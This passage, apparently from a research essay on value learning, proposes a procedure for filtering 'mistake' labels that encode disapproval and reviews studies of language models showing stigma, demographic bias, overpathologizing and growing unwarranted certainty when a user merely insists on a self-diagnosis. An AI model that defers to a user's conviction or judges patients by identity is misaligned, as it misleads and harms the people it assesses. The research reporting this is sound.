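3. Would the harm remain if nobody else objected?
4. Which mechanism has supposedly failed, and what is the evidence apart from the disputed conduct?
5. If the label is still doubtful, how doubtful is it?

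The impossibility result still applies to this procedure, because the questions rest on assumptions about what counts as an error. But many labellers might accept those assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong note that some normative assumptions are about how people would like others to idealise their preferences. Their example is someone who wants any unconscious prejudices removed. A labeller with that wish would want the filter to catch his own prejudiced labels.

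We can often check a label about means directly against the facts, as with the man who sold his house because of a rumour about prices. To find out whether a label is about means, we can ask the labeller what the person would have to learn to choose differently. If the labeller says "nothing, they just shouldn't want that", the label is about ends.

Some labels can't be sorted even then. Chan and colleagues modelled people whose perception exaggerates their losses. Such a person behaves exactly like someone who sees his losses accurately but minds them more. One investor's caution could therefore be an error about means while another's is a good way of getting what he wants, and their behaviour wouldn't show which one is mistaken.

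One test that needs no theory of the mind is to change only an irrelevant fact in the description, such as the person's race, income or politics, and ask for the label again. If the label changes, it depends on something besides the malfunction, though not necessarily on dislike. The clinicians who diagnosed Carl more often when he was described as white than as Black would have failed this test, as would doctors who diagnose ADHD more often in the youngest pupils of a class.

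Someone also has to decide which facts are irrelevant. A psychiatrist in 1960 would have agreed that his diagnosis of a gay man depended on the partner's sex, but denied that this was a problem. To apply the test, he would at least have to state his assumption that the partner's sex is relevant, which can then be examined with the next two questions.

The question about harm is a version of Kendell's causal test, so suffering caused by other people's objections doesn't support a mistake label, and neither does harm that falls only on other people. A man's neighbours may be right to condemn him for playing loud music at night, but their complaint isn't evidence that he doesn't want to play it. It is good evidence of what the neighbours want, so the learner should move the label to their records instead of deleting it.

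When answering the question about mechanism, the labeller has to set aside the disputed conduct, as the American delegation in effect did with the Soviet dissidents. "He ignores clear evidence that his food is safe" is a good answer, but "His judgment is impaired, because he wants to reform the state" is not, because it uses the disputed conduct as evidence of impairment.

The learner should assign a probability to each label that is still doubtful, rather than accept or reject it. This leaves open whether the person wants what he chose or made a mistake, so the learner should ask him before doing anything hard to undo.

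| Label | Means or ends | Changes with an irrelevant fact | Harm if nobody objected | Separate evidence of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He sold his house because of a false rumour | means | no | yes | not needed, since sale records settle it | keep |
| He won't eat because he thinks his food is poisoned | means | no | yes | ignores that his wife eats it safely | keep |
| His love for another man is an illness (1960) | ends | yes, if the partner's sex is irrelevant | little | none | discard |
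| She has grieved for too long | unclear | perhaps, with the country she lives in | yes | none named | uncertain |

### What the filter does to 1,000 labels

Suppose 300 of a designer's 1,000 mistake labels encode disapproval. The people applying the procedure flag 240 (80%) of these and wrongly flag 70 (10%) of the other 700. If the designer removes all 310 flagged labels, 690 remain, and 60 of them encode disapproval, so the share of disapproval labels falls from 30% to 8.7%.

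Now suppose those people share the disapproval. The bad labels seem obviously true to them, so they catch only 20%. They remove 60 bad labels and 70 sound ones. Of the 870 labels left, 240 (27.6%) encode disapproval, only slightly less than the original 30%.

A general formula gives the odds that a remaining label encodes disapproval:

odds after = odds before × (share of disapproval labels that pass) ÷ (share of sound labels that pass).

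With a good filter, the odds that a remaining label reflects disapproval are 3/7 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.095, which is a share of 8.7%. The filter helps only if it flags disapproval labels more often than sound ones. If the judges were so prejudiced that they caught only 5% of the disapproval labels while still flagging 10% of the rest, the share would rise from 30% to 31%, and the designer would do better not to filter.

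### When to discard a flagged label

Removing every flagged label is not always sensible, because the two kinds of error can have very different costs. Let B be the cost of keeping a disapproval label and G the cost of losing a sound one. If a flagged label has probability p of encoding disapproval, keeping it costs pB on average and discarding it costs (1 − p)G. The designer should discard it when

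p > G / (B + G).

With the good filter, 240 of the 310 flagged labels encode disapproval, so p is about 77%. With the prejudiced judges, 60 of the 130 flagged labels do, so p is about 46%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the designer should discard the flagged labels in the first case and keep them in the second.

The choice can also change when only the harm from each kind of error changes. Suppose the labels concern people who refuse food, and losing a sound label is four times as harmful as keeping a bad one, because the learner might let a deluded man starve. The threshold for removing a label rises to 80%, and even the labels the good filter flagged should stay. If the labels concern whom people love, and keeping a bad label is four times as harmful as losing a sound one, because the learner might spend years steering a man away from his partner, the threshold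 falls to 20%, and even the labels the prejudiced judges flagged should go.

It is often better to ask the person than to keep or discard a label without checking. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 10 and asking counts as a loss of 2. If a label has a 46% chance of being wrong (p = 46%), the expected loss is 4.6 for keeping it and 5.4 for discarding it, so asking is better than either, provided that the answer settles the matter. At p = 95%, discarding has an expected loss of only 0.5, so asking isn't worthwhile.

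Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, tested a filter that, like this one, can only remove labels. Language models listed diagnoses for 106 teaching cases from a DSM casebook, and the researchers scored the lists against the diagnoses the case authors intended. Each model then reviewed its own diagnoses two at a time and decided whether both were necessary.

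With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the filter removed 36 wrong diagnoses and 5 right ones. With o3-pro, a reasoning model whose first lists were already more accurate, it removed 8 wrong diagnoses and 9 right ones. If losing a right diagnosis is as bad as keeping a wrong one, the filter was worth using on GPT-4.1 but not on o3-pro. It would be worth using on GPT-4.1 as long as losing a right diagnosis was less than about seven times as bad as keeping a wrong one. A filter that works well on poor labels can do harm on better ones, so a designer who improves the labels has to check again whether the filter is worth using.

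In one of the 106 cases the patient had no disorder, but every model diagnosed something, partly because the models had been told in the prompt that the patient had at least one diagnosis. The filter couldn't correct this error because it only compared diagnoses with one another, so it always left at least one. A filter for mistake labels has to be able to remove every diagnosis when the patient has no disorder.

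### Language models as the judges

Asking these questions about many thousands of labels would take people a very long time, so a designer would probably use a language model for much of the work. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how language models judge people with mental conditions.

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, gave models short descriptions from an American survey of people with signs of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, or with only "daily troubles" such as occasional worry and poor sleep. They then asked the models questions such as whether they would live next door to the person or work closely with him. Although the instructions summarised good therapeutic practice, GPT-4o gave the stigmatising answer 38% of the time and Meta's largest Llama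 3.1 model 75%. Larger models were not clearly better, and every model always refused to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

Being reluctant to have a heavy drinker in the family is different from misjudging whether he is ill, and Moore and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict what a model does elsewhere. The models are also old by now. No model showed any stigma towards the person with ordinary troubles, which is reassuring and more relevant to the filter.

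Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, contradicted that finding in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. They had eight newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and found much more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. Most of the models they report in detail treated the ordinary troubles as symptoms, and did so more when instructed to act as a therapist. One model accepted a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to refuse her.

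The count depends on an automated judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the eight models under study. It had the fewest stigmatising passages on ordinary troubles, 18 against 40 to 58 for the others. The judge agreed closely with clinicians on a sample of 100 passages, but it may still be lenient towards reasoning like its own.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for models that act as counsellors, uses "overpathologizing" to mean unnecessarily interpreting normal emotional responses in clinical terms. In the milder form, the counsellor speculates that an everyday experience is a feature of a personality disorder. In the most severe form, the counsellor recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on very little evidence.

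How often this happens depends on the model. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) collected 9,587 judgments of 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. When a forum's own community saw little or no distress in a post, models with downloadable weights agreed only 31–44% of the time, and their errors were mostly exaggerations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also exaggerated on these posts. Claude Opus 4 erred the other way, underestimating distress in about a third of all posts. Human outsiders who didn't know which forum a post came from overestimated and underestimated about equally often, so being an outsider doesn't fully explain the models' exaggeration.

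Distress isn't the same as disorder, and these communities were not making diagnoses. But a model that overestimates the distress in a mild complaint is likely to overestimate the harm too, and so answer the question about harm wrongly.

One advantage of models over people is that researchers can easily rerun a case with a single fact changed. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave ten model configurations 1,152 descriptions that paired identical symptoms with different patients. When the symptoms clearly showed anorexia, nearly every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, Black patients had about six times White patients' odds of a depression diagnosis, and Latino patients had more than nine times. Women were less likely than men to be diagnosed with anorexia, the reverse of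 the usual stereotype. A designer who tested only clear cases would have concluded that the models were fair.

A larger study by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social identity. The models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others, and all nine showed the same pattern. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports much smaller effects from ten models given cases of bowel trouble. Black transgender patients had about one and a half times the control group's odds of being recommended a mental health assessment, and the odds for Black homeless patients were slightly higher still.

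Homeless and transgender people do suffer more distress on average, so their identity is weak evidence of distress and could justify offering an assessment. It can't justify a six- or sevenfold difference in the models' responses to otherwise identical cases, and according to the summary of Omar's study, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

Models can also treat a user's confidence as evidence. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, tested consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in the summer of 2026. In half the conversations, an imaginary user gradually supplied clinically relevant facts about whether he had ADHD. In the other half, he supplied no new clinically relevant facts but became more and more sure that he had it. The chatbots were more certain than the evidence allowed in 9.6% of replies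 when he supplied facts and 22.2% when he only became more sure. In the latter conversations, the figure was 38.2% by his fifth message.

His messages were also longer and mentioned ADHD about six times as often by the end, so repetition may explain part of the effect. Either way, a filter that asked a model whether a label rested on good evidence might pass a label because the labeller insisted on it. The chatbots did generally change their assessments in the right direction when the user gave them real clinical facts.

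### How the filter fails, and the signs

A bias that all the judges share is the worst failure, because it makes the filter's own statistics look good. The prejudiced judges, for example, flagged 130 of the 1,000 labels. A designer who believed that they caught 80% of disapproval labels and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would infer from this that only about 43 labels had encoded disapproval and that about 9 of those remained after filtering, when in fact 240 remained.

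Adding judges doesn't help if they learned from the same sources. Sankar and colleagues found that the models ranked the conditions by stigma in much the same order, and they suspect shared training data is the reason. One sign of a shared bias is that every judge's verdict shifts in the same direction when an irrelevant fact changes. Another is that the judges agree with one another but not with people who have the condition. The designer can also plant labels whose status is settled, such as old diagnoses of dissidents, and count how many the judges catch. These labels need disguising, since a model that has read about drapetomania will recognize the name and reject it.

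There may also be no agreed truth to measure the filter's errors against. The 80% and 10% figures assume that someone knows which labels are bad, but experts may disagree even about recognised disorders. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), mental health professionals and models diagnosed personality disorders from people's accounts of their own lives. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, outsiders thought that 86% of a random sample of veterans' posts were asking for support, while veterans thought that 63% were. The sample was small, but more labels from either group wouldn't show which group was right.

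In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 models with different ways of wording the question and reading the answer to make 880 automatic depression raters, then applied them all to the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Two raters that each ranked patients reasonably well still disagreed on whether a patient screened positive in 40% of cases. Reversing the order of the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

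Each rater looked reliable by itself because its scores for the eight symptoms fitted together well, but across raters this consistency was unrelated to accuracy. The sign to look for is therefore a verdict that changes with the wording or the model, even if each judge seems consistent. Lin fixed much of the problem by adjusting each rater with 40 patients' own questionnaire answers, which raised accuracy from about 60% to 75% and halved the disagreement. No questionnaire measures whether a label encodes disapproval, so a designer would first need a small set of labels that people with opposed moral views had examined and agreed on.

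Attempts to reduce false positives can discard genuine disorders. When Lin kept only the cases on which at least 80% of the adjusted raters agreed, the majority's accuracy rose to 86%. But the rule kept 82 of the 104 people who had screened negative and only 24 of the 45 who had screened positive. A filter that deleted disputed labels in the same way would lose nearly half of the real cases, even as measured accuracy rose. This is the main reason to keep doubtful labels and attach a probability to each. Aquilina and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told models which community a post came from. The models exaggerated less, but on the women's forum the share of posts whose distress they underestimated rose from 8% to 17%.

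The designer can check for this failure by looking at the discarded labels. If most of them concern conditions whose mechanism nobody has found, the filter may be discarding labels because the mechanism is unknown rather than because the labels rest on disapproval. It also helps to ask people who once had the condition. A man who has recovered from the belief that his food was poisoned may well say that his doctors were right, and his answer counts for more than another opinion from the judges.

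Finally, a single label can mix malfunction with disapproval. A woman who calls her brother "a lazy drunk who can't even remember his children's names" is being contemptuous, but his memory problem may be real and serious. An aunt who says of another man, "I do worry that he hasn't found a nice girl," is gentler, but she is only expressing a view about how he should live.

A language model could easily flag the wrong label. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that models used to detect stigma often treated negativity, toxicity or superficial wording as evidence of it. The names of genuine disorders can also include everyday insults, such as "narcissistic", so a filter that flags rude words would tend to remove them.

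A mixed label usually weakens but doesn't disappear when someone changes an irrelevant fact. If labellers rate the brother's condition at 6 out of 7 when he is poor and 4 when he is rich, about two points depend on his poverty and the rest needs another explanation. The learner should split the label before asking the five questions, keeping the claim about the brother's memory, which a doctor can test, and treating his sister's opinion of his drinking as information about her.
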